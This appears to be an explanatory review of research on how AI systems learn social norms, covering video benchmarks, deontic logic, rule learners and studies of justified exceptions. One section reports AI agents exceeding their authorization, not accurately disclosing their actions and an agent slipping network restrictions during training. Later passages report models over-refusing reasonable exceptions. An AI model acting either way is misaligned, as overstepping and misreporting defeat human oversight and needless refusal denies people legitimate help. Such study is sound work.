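Models did much worse when they had to find the facts in a video. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person video clips. For each question, the model chose the best of five next actions and the best of five justifications. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the right answer is to move to dry ground first instead of wading in or walking away. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for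 people. Without the video it scored 22.1%, worse than giving the same answer to every question. Rezaei and colleagues attributed more than 70% of the errors they examined to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and all the people who checked the answers were from the United States. Some of the official answers are also doubtful. *NoRA* reports that its own researchers reviewed them and often disagreed, mostly because the answers neglected safety and coordination. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, for example, the official answer concerned cleaning up afterwards. Even so, people predicted the official answers far better than the models did.

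A network that has learned a norm should give the same verdict when irrelevant details change. *EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a pilot that added a wrong option to each of 543 *EgoNormia* questions. In two comparisons, accuracy was 57.5% and 62.6% when the added option was a random action from another video. It fell to 42.4% and 32.4% when the option was an action visible in the same clip, and the models chose that option 35% and 52% of the time. This weakens the case for acting by pattern completion, because an action already in view may look like a natural continuation of the scene even when it is the wrong thing to do.

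But the verdict should change when a detail that matters changes. *NormViz* (2026) describes a test that uses pairs of images that contrast on a single cultural norm, checked by people from 16 countries. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly, so a model that called every image acceptable would classify half the images correctly but get no credit.

The *NoRA* test removes the answer options altogether. For each of 1,420 clips, a model must propose next actions and support each one with visible facts and reasons. Its score is

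R = (Q_A · Q_F · Q_S)^(1/3)

where Q_A, Q_F and Q_S measure how well its actions, its facts and the links between them match a reference annotation. The 12 models tested often found a plausible action and the relevant facts. But they missed many other reasonable actions and often attached the wrong support to the ones they proposed. The score is lenient about this last mistake, since a correct answer with its reasons swapped for wrong ones still got 0.83.

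The same act can be a good or bad response to a situation, depending on the reason for it. In an example from *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, donating to Doctors Without Borders is a good response when done because people are dying, but not when done because most doctors have brown eyes. A model may give good reasons for an act but have acted on different ones.

### Having the norm and not using it

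*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow unstated norms. It used 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks such as crossing a road, waiting in a queue or respecting someone's belongings. The model received a first-person view and an ordinary goal, which it could reach with or without breaking the norm. On average, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They complied more often when the prompt named a broad category such as traffic rules, and more often still when it stated the rule.

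To find out what the models lacked, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help, including the five best matches from NormBank, a collection of 150,000 written norms, and a description of the relevant objects and positions that contained no norm. The description improved compliance more than the norms did. This supports the claim that the network has already learned the norms, since pointing out the facts was enough to make it follow some of them. It also means that an agent can learn a norm and still break it most of the time. The numbers depend on a small set of norms, because each task type makes up an eleventh of the total, so a model that overlooks one type entirely loses nine percentage points.

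Worked examples may help more than general rules. When Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o five similar *EgoNormia* questions with their answers, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Randomly chosen questions raised it only to 41.3%.

### Conventions among language models

So far the norms have come from people. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behavior that people reproduce because of precedent. In principle this can also happen among language models, and Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) that it does.

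Pattern completion can produce a convention without any model stating a rule. Suppose models meet in pairs, need a common name for something, and remember their recent meetings. A model tends to repeat the name it has heard more often, so its partners hear that name more often too. A chance lead then grows until everyone uses the same name. Human groups can also switch conventions. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a minority converted everyone else once it exceeded about 25% of the group.

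Critics replied that a language model trained on reports of similar experiments with people could reproduce their results from memory, and that an observer could not tell the difference. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed and mention preliminary results on how populations of models differ from single models.

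The objection does little to weaken the claim that networks carry human norms, because that claim is about what they absorbed in training. It matters more for whether models can develop or pick up a convention that is not in their training data. A shared name is also weaker than a norm, because group members need not demand that others use it.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said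 that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

The norm against exceeding one's authority is among the most familiar in working life, and it appears many times in the human text used to train models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The model had become better at not giving up on hard tasks. Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man agent made a similar trade-off, eating ghosts whenever the points outweighed the learned penalty.

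Other OpenAI models crossed limits in the same year. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline during training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The UK's AI Security Institute found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra, which was already released, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized software supply-chain attacks.

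These cases look more like indifference to side effects than like an actor forgetting its part, contrary to what Leibo and colleagues expected. But they were considering models that learn by imitating people, and developers now also train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks. The press reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers also train such models on written rules, so the cases do not isolate the effect of leaving norms implicit. Still, a model's good judgment about written cases is weak evidence that it will follow a norm that conflicts with its task.

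### Rules that a language model writes down

If models comply more often when the prompt contains the rule, a program can write the rule into the prompt first. Zhao and colleagues trained a program that uses the scene and the goal to write a short note on the relevant evidence and the norm that probably applies. In the first version of *NormAct* (2026), the planner both reached the goal and kept the norm in 46.7% of tasks with such notes, up from 24.2% without them. Because the program infers the norm from the scene, it relies on what people already expect there and would miss a purely local rule.

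Other researchers have models write norms from observed behavior. In one experiment in *VideoNorms* (2025), a model received a video clip, its transcript and a category of norm, and had to state the specific norm shown, such as offering a brief handshake when meeting business contacts. GPT-5 graded how well the statement matched a reference. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an openly available model, averaged 2.2 on a five-point scale over 189 clips from one television show. A high grade would not establish whether the behavior was a norm or a habit, because a clip of two people shaking hands doesn't show whether anyone would have minded if they hadn't.

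*NormGym* provides that missing evidence by publicly sanctioning neighbors who break the hidden norm. At every step of Li and colleagues' test, the newcomer, a model, can see its last ten steps and a list of all violations so far, and it writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. After 200 steps, its final statement is fixed, and the model must act on it in new episodes, half of them in a layout it has never seen. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a model that ignores the norm to save time fails.

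These communities provide clearer evidence than most real ones, because every violation draws an immediate sanction and at least one neighbor breaks the rule during the learning period. A Bayesian learner given the 50 possible norms could discard a norm as soon as somebody broke it without being sanctioned. But it would need that list, whereas a language model generates its own candidates. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict which actions were permissible for themselves and for others. This helped somewhat, but the models hardly improved at learning from what others did.

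The models in *NormGym* wrote their rules in words. Some of the rules would also be short as temporal logic formulas. A ban on entering a marked zone is G ¬*zone*, and a rule that one must visit the zone before sitting down is (¬*sit* U *zone*) ∨ G ¬*sit*. Other rules are harder to express this way. A rule that a queue must zigzag requires propositions about where everyone else is standing, and a limit on the number of people in an area requires a proposition about how many people are there.

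Writing the rule as a formula would let a separate program check it against all 200 steps of the recording. This could help with the models' main weakness, which is that they have a full list of violations but only the last ten steps of everyone's compliant behavior. However, the program could confirm the right rule only if the model had proposed it.

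## Telling obligations, prohibitions, permissions and habits apart

A program may check the rule "every shopper takes a basket" against a thousand recordings and find it true each time, but that doesn't show whether shoppers have to take one. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) notes that norms describe ideal or acceptable behavior, not what is actually the case. Several of the learners described so far don't address this distinction because they can give only one kind of answer. Scobee and Sastry's program returns only prohibitions, and Kasenberg and Scheutz's search returned rules even for an agent that only preferred some cells of a grid to others.

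A habit is a permitted action that people happen to take nearly every time. With lack of interest, the action is permitted but nobody takes it. To tell a habit from an obligation, a learner has to know how the community regards skipping the action, but people with the habit rarely skip it.

### What the camera leaves open

| Recording | Possible norm | Other explanation | Observation that would help |
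|---|---|---|---|
| Every shopper takes a basket | Obligation | Their hands would be full without one | Someone who wants only chewing gum takes no basket, and a clerk sends her back for one or doesn't |
| Every shopper starts with the vegetables | Obligation | Habit, or the vegetables are by the entrance | Someone starts with the bread |
| Every shopper passes the till | Obligation | The only way out leads past it | The shop opens a side door |
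| Nobody opens the door behind the fish counter | Prohibition | Nothing behind it interests them | Someone looking for a toilet tries the handle |
| Some shoppers read the magazines and some don't | Permission | A ban that some people break | A clerk sees someone reading |

If shoppers keep queuing at the till when they could walk straight out of the side door, convenience no longer explains the queue, but honesty or fear of the cameras might. The magazine example shows that differences in what people do don't prove permission. Such differences can also arise from people's roles, since staff are allowed through the door behind the fish counter and customers are not.

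### Obligatory until somebody does something else

Scheutz and Little's learner, which an earlier section mentioned in passing, assigns a status to every action from demonstrations alone. For each state and each task it applies three rules:

1. If the demonstrators took only one action in that state, the action is obligatory.
2. If they took different actions there, all of those actions are permitted.
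3. Any action that nobody took there is forbidden, unless the learner has an instruction or other evidence to the contrary.

If two shoppers take different routes from the entrance to the baskets, the learner marks both first steps as permitted and every later step on each route as obligatory. It keeps a separate list for each part of the shopping trip, so a shopper on the same square can have different obligations on the way to the baskets and on the way to the milk.

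New demonstrations can turn an inferred obligation into a permission, but not the reverse. If one shopper carried unpaid food past the till, the learner would permanently treat paying there as optional. Scheutz and Little exclude this case by assuming that all demonstrators keep the same norms.

In a second phase, the agent learns to do the task by reinforcement learning. It must take the obligatory action where there is one, and otherwise tries only permitted actions. Scheutz and Little argue that the agent cannot break a norm while it learns if actions always have their intended results, because norm-abiding agents took all of these actions.

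Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket on a 19 × 23 grid. The task was to reach the baskets from anywhere in the shop, and the state recorded only the agent's position. Of the 437 squares, 88 were inaccessible or already next to the baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner assigned an obligatory action to 278 of the remaining 349 squares, or 80%. An agent bound by these rules completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an unconstrained agent needed about 1,500 training episodes to do well. Scheutz and Little report that the constrained agent never violated a norm.

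They also ran maximum entropy IRL on the task. It took about 50 hours and recovered a reward much like the demonstrator's, with 1,000 points for reaching the baskets and a loss of 1 point per step. They mention no penalty for breaking norms in the recovered reward, although the demonstrator had trained with one. An agent that loses a point per step avoids walls and shelves anyway, because walking into them wastes steps, so the demonstrations may have contained little evidence of that penalty.

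### Duties that were only the best moves

Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one in that state, and a "forbidden" one merely suboptimal. This is likely because their demonstrator was a program trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action in each state will bring. The program earned 1,000 points for reaching the baskets, and lost 1 point per step and 50 per norm violation. There are usually several equally short routes across an open floor, but such a program tends to repeat whichever step has the slightly higher estimate. A thousand demonstrations from it therefore show nearly the same route. Human shoppers would take different steps on many of those 278 squares, and the learner would then reclassify the "obligatory" actions there as permitted.

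The guarantee against violations can also fail when a norm limits duration. One norm in the simulation forbids standing too close to the exit for too long. If a demonstrator waits there for one step and then moves on, the learner permits both actions on that square. An agent could then block the exit for an hour while choosing only permitted actions.

For more general norms, Scheutz and Little use a second algorithm, which looks for squares that all the demonstrations have in common. It takes these squares in order and notes which propositions change between one and the next. For each change, it proposes an obligation to bring about the new value at some point. They applied it to two trips through the shop, one for chicken and one for lettuce. Neither shopper had a basket on reaching the square numbered 307, and both had one afterwards. The learner concluded

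F O *holds*(*agent*, *basket*)

meaning that at some point the agent must be holding a basket. At the next shared square both baskets had food in them, so having a non-empty basket also became an obligation, followed by paying and by being at the exit.

These four obligations are the steps of the plan that the experimenters gave the demonstrator: fetch a basket, collect the items, pay and leave. The simulation checks for twelve kinds of norm violation, and a visitor who took no basket, picked up no food and left by the exit would commit none of them. The two that concern buying are leaving with unpaid food and breaking off at a food counter or checkout before completing the purchase. The learner therefore listed the demonstrator's goals as obligations, including a duty to shop where the simulation prohibits theft.

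More varied demonstrations would only partly fix this. If one visitor walked in, looked around and left with nothing, not every trip would include a non-empty basket, so the algorithm would drop that false duty. It would also drop the duty to pay, because that visitor paid for nothing. The algorithm can't generate the rule that people must pay if they have taken goods. It also can't find a ban that everybody respects, such as one on lingering in the exit, because obeying it changes no proposition.

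### Defaults for actions nobody has taken

Rule 3 above is one of two possible defaults. The other is that anything not forbidden is allowed, as in the standard definition of permission. Scobee and Sastry's learner starts with this default and adds prohibitions. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomers start close to it, because they initially give every norm a low probability.

In the simulated shop, customers may put unwanted food back, but only on the right shelf. If no demonstrator ever puts food back, a learner that forbids unseen actions can't return a chicken it doesn't want, while one that allows them may put it on the wrong shelf. AIhub gives a similar example of a self-driving car that obeys every safety constraint but still seems rude or bizarre to other drivers.

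Watching for longer helps the restrictive learner with actions that are allowed but rare. If 1% of shoppers take an allowed action in some state, the chance of never seeing it in 100 visits to that state is 0.99^100, or 37%. After 500 visits it is below 1%. Longer observation doesn't help with allowed actions that nobody wants to take, because the learner will never see them.

The restrictive default also fails when chance puts the agent in a state no demonstrator has visited, because every action there counts as forbidden. A crowd might push it onto such a square, for example. Scheutz and Little suggest that the agent could try actions until it gets back to a familiar state, use its higher-level obligations as a guide, or consult a model trained on similar tasks. The first suggestion means dropping the default in the states the agent knows least about.

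An agent doesn't need the same default for everything. Let p be the probability that an unseen action is forbidden, v the harm of doing it if it is, and c the cost of avoiding it needlessly. Avoiding the action is better when

p · v > (1 − p) · c, or equivalently p > c / (c + v)

If a violation is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the agent should avoid anything with more than a 10% chance of being forbidden. Touching a stranger is far worse than walking down the wrong aisle, so a sensible agent would be restrictive about touching people and permissive about which aisle it uses.

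Signs also provide evidence about whether unmentioned actions are allowed by default. A shop that posts "no dogs" and "no smoking" implies that most other things are allowed, because otherwise it would not need to single out dogs. A museum that posts "visitors may touch this exhibit" implies that visitors may not touch the others. A learner that records only positions and actions misses this information.

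### Obligation as what the best actions share

*Learning a Robot's Social Obligations from Comparisons of Observed Behavior* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) uses a different kind of evidence, comparisons between behaviors. Comparisons fit the deontic logics that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have studied, because obligations in these logics follow from a ranking of outcomes. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) describes one of them, dominance act utilitarianism. One action dominates another if it does better whatever the other agents do, and an action is optimal if no available action dominates it. An agent ought to bring about A if every optimal action guarantees A.

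Suppose a shopper with a full basket can pay at the first till or the second, each worth 10, or walk out without paying, worth 3. Both optimal actions include paying, so she ought to pay. She has no obligation to use either till in particular, even if she has always used the first, because the other is just as good. On this definition, habit doesn't make an action obligatory. But if the first till is slightly nearer and using it is worth 10.1, paying there becomes the only optimal action, so she ought to do that.

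The result depends on whose values these are. If they are the shopper's own, the logic returns what is best for her. In the formal definition, all the agents jointly assign a value to each course of events, which is closer to a community's view. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), another paper by the pair, suggests combining the logic with IRL to learn an agent's obligations by watching it. The values would then be the agent's own again, because IRL infers the values that the agent's behavior maximizes.

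Comparisons can supply the second reading if members of the community make them. If someone ranks a visit where the shopper pays above one where she doesn't, but ranks starting with vegetables no higher than starting with bread, the learner can infer that paying matters and the order doesn't. Rankings still don't separate what is required from what is admirable. A visit is better if the shopper helps a stranger reach the top shelf, so this definition makes helping a duty, although few people would reproach her for walking past.

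The definition also produces too many obligations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), apply a probabilistic version to agents trained by reinforcement learning. They observe that such an agent may technically have thousands of obligations, including trivial ones such as starting from its starting state. Their program therefore uses a designer's feedback to learn which obligations she finds interesting. By this definition, Scheutz and Little's learner was right wherever the demonstrator had a single best step, because that step was an obligation relative to the demonstrator's reward, even though nobody in a shop would demand it.

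### What the rule costs the person who keeps it

An action that benefits the person who takes it can be explained without a norm. Oldenburg and Tan therefore have their agents infer norms from "apparent violations of self-interest". The table uses their model of choice to show how much this matters. It assumes, as in the earlier apple example, that a person loses 5 units of value by breaking a norm, and it varies how much she gives up by behaving as the norm would require.

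| Cost of behaving this way | Probability without the norm | Probability with the norm | Factor in favor of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (she benefits) | 0.88 | 0.999 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 41 |

A shopper who takes a basket because she needs one provides almost no evidence of a norm, but one who goes back for a basket to carry a packet of chewing gum provides much more.

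Habits can distort this calculation. If a shopper starts with the vegetables on ten visits and has no reason to prefer them, the odds of a norm double with each visit, which multiplies them by about a thousand in total. But her ten visits reflect one habit, so they should count roughly once. Ten different shoppers are better evidence, because their habits should differ unless the layout of the shop steers them all the same way. What someone gives up also doesn't show whether she is following a norm or a personal conviction. A vegan gives up a cheap dinner every time she passes the meat counter, but the other customers don't expect it of her.

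### Reactions to both alternatives

Reproaches show what people demand of one another, but the learner needs to see how people react both when someone takes an action and when someone omits it. People reproach others for omitting an obligatory action or taking a prohibited one. If an action is permitted in the everyday sense, they reproach no one for taking or omitting it. For example, if a clerk watches a shopper read a magazine and says nothing, the silence is evidence that reading isn't forbidden. To learn that reading isn't required either, the learner must also see a shopper ignore the magazines without being reproached.

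The vegetable question works the same way. If people reproach nearly every violation, one customer who starts with the bread and meets no objection is strong evidence of a habit. If they reproach only a quarter of violations, each such customer multiplies the odds of an obligation by 0.75, and it takes ten to reduce the odds to about 6% of their starting value. Where everybody has the habit, the learner may wait a long time to see anyone start with the bread, and sanction mining doesn't help.

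A robot could start with the bread and observe the response. This kind of experiment would be reasonable for vegetables but unacceptable for theft, so the robot would first need to know roughly how serious a violation might be.

### Instruction and the scope of a rule

A reproach often doesn't make clear which rule someone broke. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) describes a robot that is forbidden to pick up an object belonging to a person named Xuan. From this one ban, the robot can't tell whether the rule covers only that object, everything on the table, or all owned objects. After two more examples of forbidden objects with owners, the robot can pick up an object that belongs to nobody.

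A simple calculation shows why so few examples can be enough. Suppose there are ten objects on the table and four have owners. If everything were forbidden and the teacher picked her examples at random, the chance that three different examples all had owners would be

4/10 · 3/9 · 2/8 = 1/30

If only owned objects were forbidden, the chance would be 1. Three examples favor this narrower rule by 30 to 1, while the first alone favored it by only 2.5 to 1. The calculation assumes that the teacher chose the examples at random. If the robot had reached only for owned objects, the same three corrections would give no evidence about whether unowned objects were forbidden. If all three objects were Xuan's, an even narrower rule forbidding only Xuan's belongings would fit better.

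A robot can also ask what kind of norm applies. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), the robot Pepper starts with a set of actions it can perform, such as talking, but no information about their status in a given setting. In each new setting, it asks a human partner which of its actions are obligatory, forbidden or permissible. It stores each answer with an uncertainty interval, which it adjusts when it gets another answer. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, also attach uncertainty to deontic norms, using Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes ignorance from disagreement. An interval from 0 to 1 means that the robot has no evidence, and an interval that has shrunk to 0.5 means that its evidence is evenly divided. This distinction lets a robot decide whether to ask another question or accept that people disagree.

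Asking about every action in every setting would be tedious for the partner. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit have a learner generalize from cases in which an action is already known to be required, forbidden or permissible. They assume that an action's status results from reasons of different weights for and against it, so the weights can apply to new cases. The learner still relies on judgments that somebody has supplied, and a single informant may call something forbidden because she dislikes it. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues recommend starting with an empirical study of which norms are relevant, then repeatedly testing the robot's conduct against feedback from the community. A few customers' answers to "would you mind if someone started with the bread?" would show whether starting with the vegetables is an obligation or just a habit,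 which recordings alone could not show.

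## Telling a justified exception from a mistake

A fire alarm sounds in a supermarket, and a shopper runs out with a basket of food she has not paid for. A learner that has already inferred the rule "pay before leaving" can keep the rule and count her exit as a mistake or a theft, add an exception for alarms, or drop the rule. Scobee and Sastry's program would drop it, because it rejects any ban that is broken even once. Learners that allow for some violations would treat hers like any other. Cranefield and Dhiman's search could in principle add the exception, because its grammar can generate norms with special cases.

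### When an exception is worth adding

Suppose the learner compares two rules. Under the plain rule, 99% of shoppers pay before leaving and 1% don't, through error or dishonesty. The rival rule is the same, except that each shopper has a 50% chance of paying during an alarm. Because the rival rule is longer, the learner gives it a prior probability 1,024 times lower. That penalty would be right if an alarm were one of 1,024 equally plausible conditions for an exception.

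During an alarm, an unpaid exit has probability 0.5 under the rule with the exception and 0.01 under the plain rule, so observing one favors the exception by 50 to 1. Observing a paid exit favors the plain rule by only about 2 to 1 (0.99 to 0.5).

| Exits during alarms | Evidence for the exception | Odds after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unpaid | 50 to 1 | 0.05 to 1 |
| 2 unpaid | 2,500 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
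| 4 unpaid, 1 paid | about 3 million to 1 | about 3,000 to 1 |

After one unpaid exit during an alarm, the learner should still consider a mistake or a theft more likely, and give a probability of about 5% to alarms being an exception. It has no good reason to drop the rule. If 99 of 100 shoppers pay on ordinary days, the odds are more than 10²⁷ to 1 in favor of the plain rule over the hypothesis that paying is always a coin toss.

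### What the alarm example assumes

The result depends on the error rate the learner assumes. If it expected 20% of shoppers not to pay, four unpaid exits out of five would favor the exception by only 24 to 1, far short of the penalty. A learner that is very tolerant of errors will therefore treat most exceptions as mistakes. The calculation also treats the five shoppers as independent. If they all left during the same alarm and four of them followed the first, their exits provide evidence closer to that of one independent exit than five.

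Most importantly, the learner must already have "alarm" in its vocabulary. Suppose it has no proposition for the alarm and watches 1,000 visits, five of them during alarms. It sees about ten ordinary thefts and four other unpaid exits. A 1% error rate would produce 14 or more unpaid exits about 13% of the time, so the total doesn't look unusual. The other logical learners also depend on a designer to choose their propositions. A larger vocabulary helps only up to a point, because each condition needs a much larger penalty when there are a million possible ones.

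Even with the right vocabulary, the calculation shows only that people break the rule under some condition, not that anyone accepts it. If four in five shoppers left without paying whenever the clerk's back was turned, the same calculation would give the rule "pay before leaving, unless nobody is looking". The alarm is an exception because people who know what happened don't blame the shopper for leaving without paying. Researchers have therefore asked people directly when breaking a rule is acceptable.

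### Jumping the queue

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the answers of 301 people about queues at a deli, an airport security check and a bathroom. Each person judged some of 25 reasons for going to the front. The answers fit neither a rule against cutting in, which would have produced low approval throughout, nor a rule that allows cutting in unless the person wants the main service, such as buying food at the deli.

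In *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), 88% of respondents would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first, while 5% would do the same for a traveler whose flight leaves in three hours. Both people want the main service.

Approval varied gradually across the 25 reasons. Each person could only answer yes or no, so 60% approval might mean that most people were unsure or that the group contained two firm camps. A learner that stores one exception for everybody can't represent either case.

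Participants also rated how much better or worse off the cutter and the others in line would be. One question asked what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in. Awad and colleagues found that answers to this question correlated most strongly with whether people approved. They call this reasoning universalization, following earlier work by Levine and others, who describe it as asking "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" The queue would hardly slow down if everyone who dropped a spoon went to the front for a new one, because few people drop spoons, but there would be no queue if everyone who wanted a sandwich went to the front.

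The correlation does not prove that people reach their verdicts this way, because someone who already disapproves may imagine worse consequences. To apply the test, a learner also needs a model of what would happen in situations that have never been recorded.

Awad and colleagues suggest that people follow rules by fast, automatic thinking and use slower thinking to find exceptions, but they did not measure speed. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that suggests the opposite for a related question, whether somebody had broken a rule. People who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to the rule's purpose, and less to its wording, than those who had to wait 15 seconds. Both may be right, because judging that someone broke a rule is different from judging that breaking it was acceptable.

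### What the owner would agree to

Some exceptions depend on whether the person the rule protects would agree to them. Taking coffee from a colleague's desk breaks a property rule, but it may be acceptable if she would consent, perhaps because she expects to need some of yours one day. Levine and others tested such reasoning in 2018 with a story that Jin and colleagues reuse. In the story, a stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbor's property without asking the neighbor. The offers range from 100 dollars to a million, and the requests range from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. In one version, the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son if Hank refuses.

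Only 3% of respondents thought Hank could break all the neighbor's windows for 100 dollars. Many accept painting the mailbox for a million, especially if Hank shares the money. If he passes on a share s of an offer X, and the damage is worth D to the neighbor, she should agree when

s · X > D

Half a million dollars covers almost any price she puts on a blue mailbox. To estimate D, the researchers asked 100 people how much someone would have to pay them to accept each kind of damage.

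The inequality can't explain every case. When the stranger threatened Hank's son, 87% of respondents thought Hank could paint over a mural by the neighbor's daughter, though the neighbor received nothing. They may have thought that the neighbor would agree if she imagined herself in Hank's place, or that a life matters more than a mural. A recording would show a man painting over somebody else's mural, but not the threat, the offer or what the neighbor would have said.

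### Language models on exceptions

Jin and colleagues turned these studies into a test for language models. It has 148 cases about three rules, which concern queues, property and an invented ban on "cannonballing" into a summer camp's pool. In some cases the camp bans cannonballing because the splashes would ruin children's art, and in others because the noise would distract the children. Of the people asked, 70% would let a child jump in to escape a bee. When the ban is meant to protect the art, only 32% would let a child jump in with a big splash but no loud noise.

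The majority approved of breaking the rule in 39% of the cases, so a program that always refused would be right 61% of the time. InstructGPT, one of the strongest language models of 2022, was right 64% of the time, and nearly all its errors were refusals of exceptions that most people allowed. Jin and colleagues then had the model answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose before giving a verdict. Accuracy rose only to 66%, but the errors were less one-sided. On the questions about purpose, the model did about as well as random guessing.

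Later tests use other cases and much stronger models. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared 303 people with models that included Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has six scenarios, each with ten degrees of departure from a stated policy. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake for no more than 10 dollars. When the flour cost one cent more, 92% of people bought it. In another, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, but a customer's shirt arrived torn. In that case, 73% of people accepted the return.

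The models usually refused. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and degree, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, did so in 48. People's decisions also depended on degree. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area and 91% refused one 15 miles outside, while the models mostly refused both.

Telling the models to reason by a particular ethical theory did not help. When told to consider only consequences, GPT-4o argued that overspending by a cent could damage the friend's trust. It also recommended telling the friend about the price, which is sensible if the friend can be reached, but the test counted this answer as a refusal. Some of the gap between people and models may therefore come from allowing only yes or no answers.

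Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained OpenAI models on just 50 human answers with explanations, and the models' decisions came closer to human ones, including in scenarios unrelated to the training examples. Training on answers without explanations helped only in some cases. This is discouraging for learning from observed behavior, because a recording contains people's decisions but not their reasons.

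Nunes and colleagues found much closer agreement between models and people in cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to keep noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's guide dog violates the wording but not the purpose, while a squawking parrot disturbs customers even though the rule mentions only dogs. The 115 human participants and the models all gave weight to both wording and purpose. To check that the models were not repeating published answers, the researchers wrote new cases after the models' training had ended and found the same pattern. In a second group of models, which included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.91 and the lowest was 0.77.

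These results are compatible with the refusals, because Nunes and colleagues asked whether somebody had broken a rule, while DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues asked the model what it would do. The dog case also states the rule's purpose, but the shirt policy doesn't, so a model has to supply one. The evidence that models understand purposes therefore mostly shows that they can use a stated purpose.

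A model can also recognize that a rule has lost its force and still follow it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven families of models on requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, and reports that they declined in 75% of cases, even when they discussed what was wrong with the rule. The OpenAI agents that exceeded their authority made the opposite mistake, so such systems are not always strict. They may be stricter when enforcing a rule on someone else than when it obstructs their own task.

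### The spirit of a norm

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who helped develop the search for explicit formulas, has also argued that a formula can miss what matters about a norm. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) use "spirit" to mean the unstated purposes and limits that competent people grasp when they follow a norm. In their view, someone who keeps queuing in a grocery store after the fire alarm sounds is oblivious rather than compliant.

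Their other scenarios involve robots in public places. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot stopped in a curb cut, the ramp from sidewalk to street, and blocked a person in a wheelchair trying to leave the crosswalk. Waiting for the light and keeping a distance from people are sound norms, but they are not meant to trap anybody. A hospital robot should answer a visitor's greeting, but not by stopping in a busy hallway.

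People can also exploit a rule's wording. A host who puts out cookies with a sign saying "Take One" could wait until each guest has had a cookie, then take the whole plate because it is only one plate. A shopper in the line for 12 items or fewer may bring 12 large cases of bottles. Neither breaks the rule as written, so onlookers are more likely to roll their eyes than to demand a penalty. A learner that relies on sanctions would probably miss these cases.

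Arnold and Scheutz conclude that designers can't write down all the exceptions in advance, because norms have to apply in situations nobody has met. A learner can't collect them from examples either, because praise or blame for an act doesn't reveal the reason for it. An IRL learner that has seen pushing only in other contexts would not push a distracted pedestrian out of the path of a truck, since its learned reward would probably not account for the harm the push prevents. Arnold and Scheutz also doubt that training on human feedback would capture the spirit of a request such as "wait for your turn", and ask whether 100 examples would be enough, or 1,000, or more.

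They keep explicit norms. They propose that an agent first learn which situations count as the same context, which norms apply in each context, and which norms to follow when it can't meet them all. It should then learn how best to reach its goals. They consider this last step solved and the others open problems.

### Defaults, purposes and questions

One reply is to write rules that hold by default and give way to further information. Logicians call such rules defeasible. Arnold and Scheutz do this themselves for the duty to give directions to someone who asks, by adding the condition that the context is "normal". It is not normal if the person asking is a robber on the run, or if both people are in a theater where talking isn't allowed. For the supermarket, let *paid* mean that the shopper has already paid:

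G((*out* ∧ *goods* ∧ *normal*) → *paid*)

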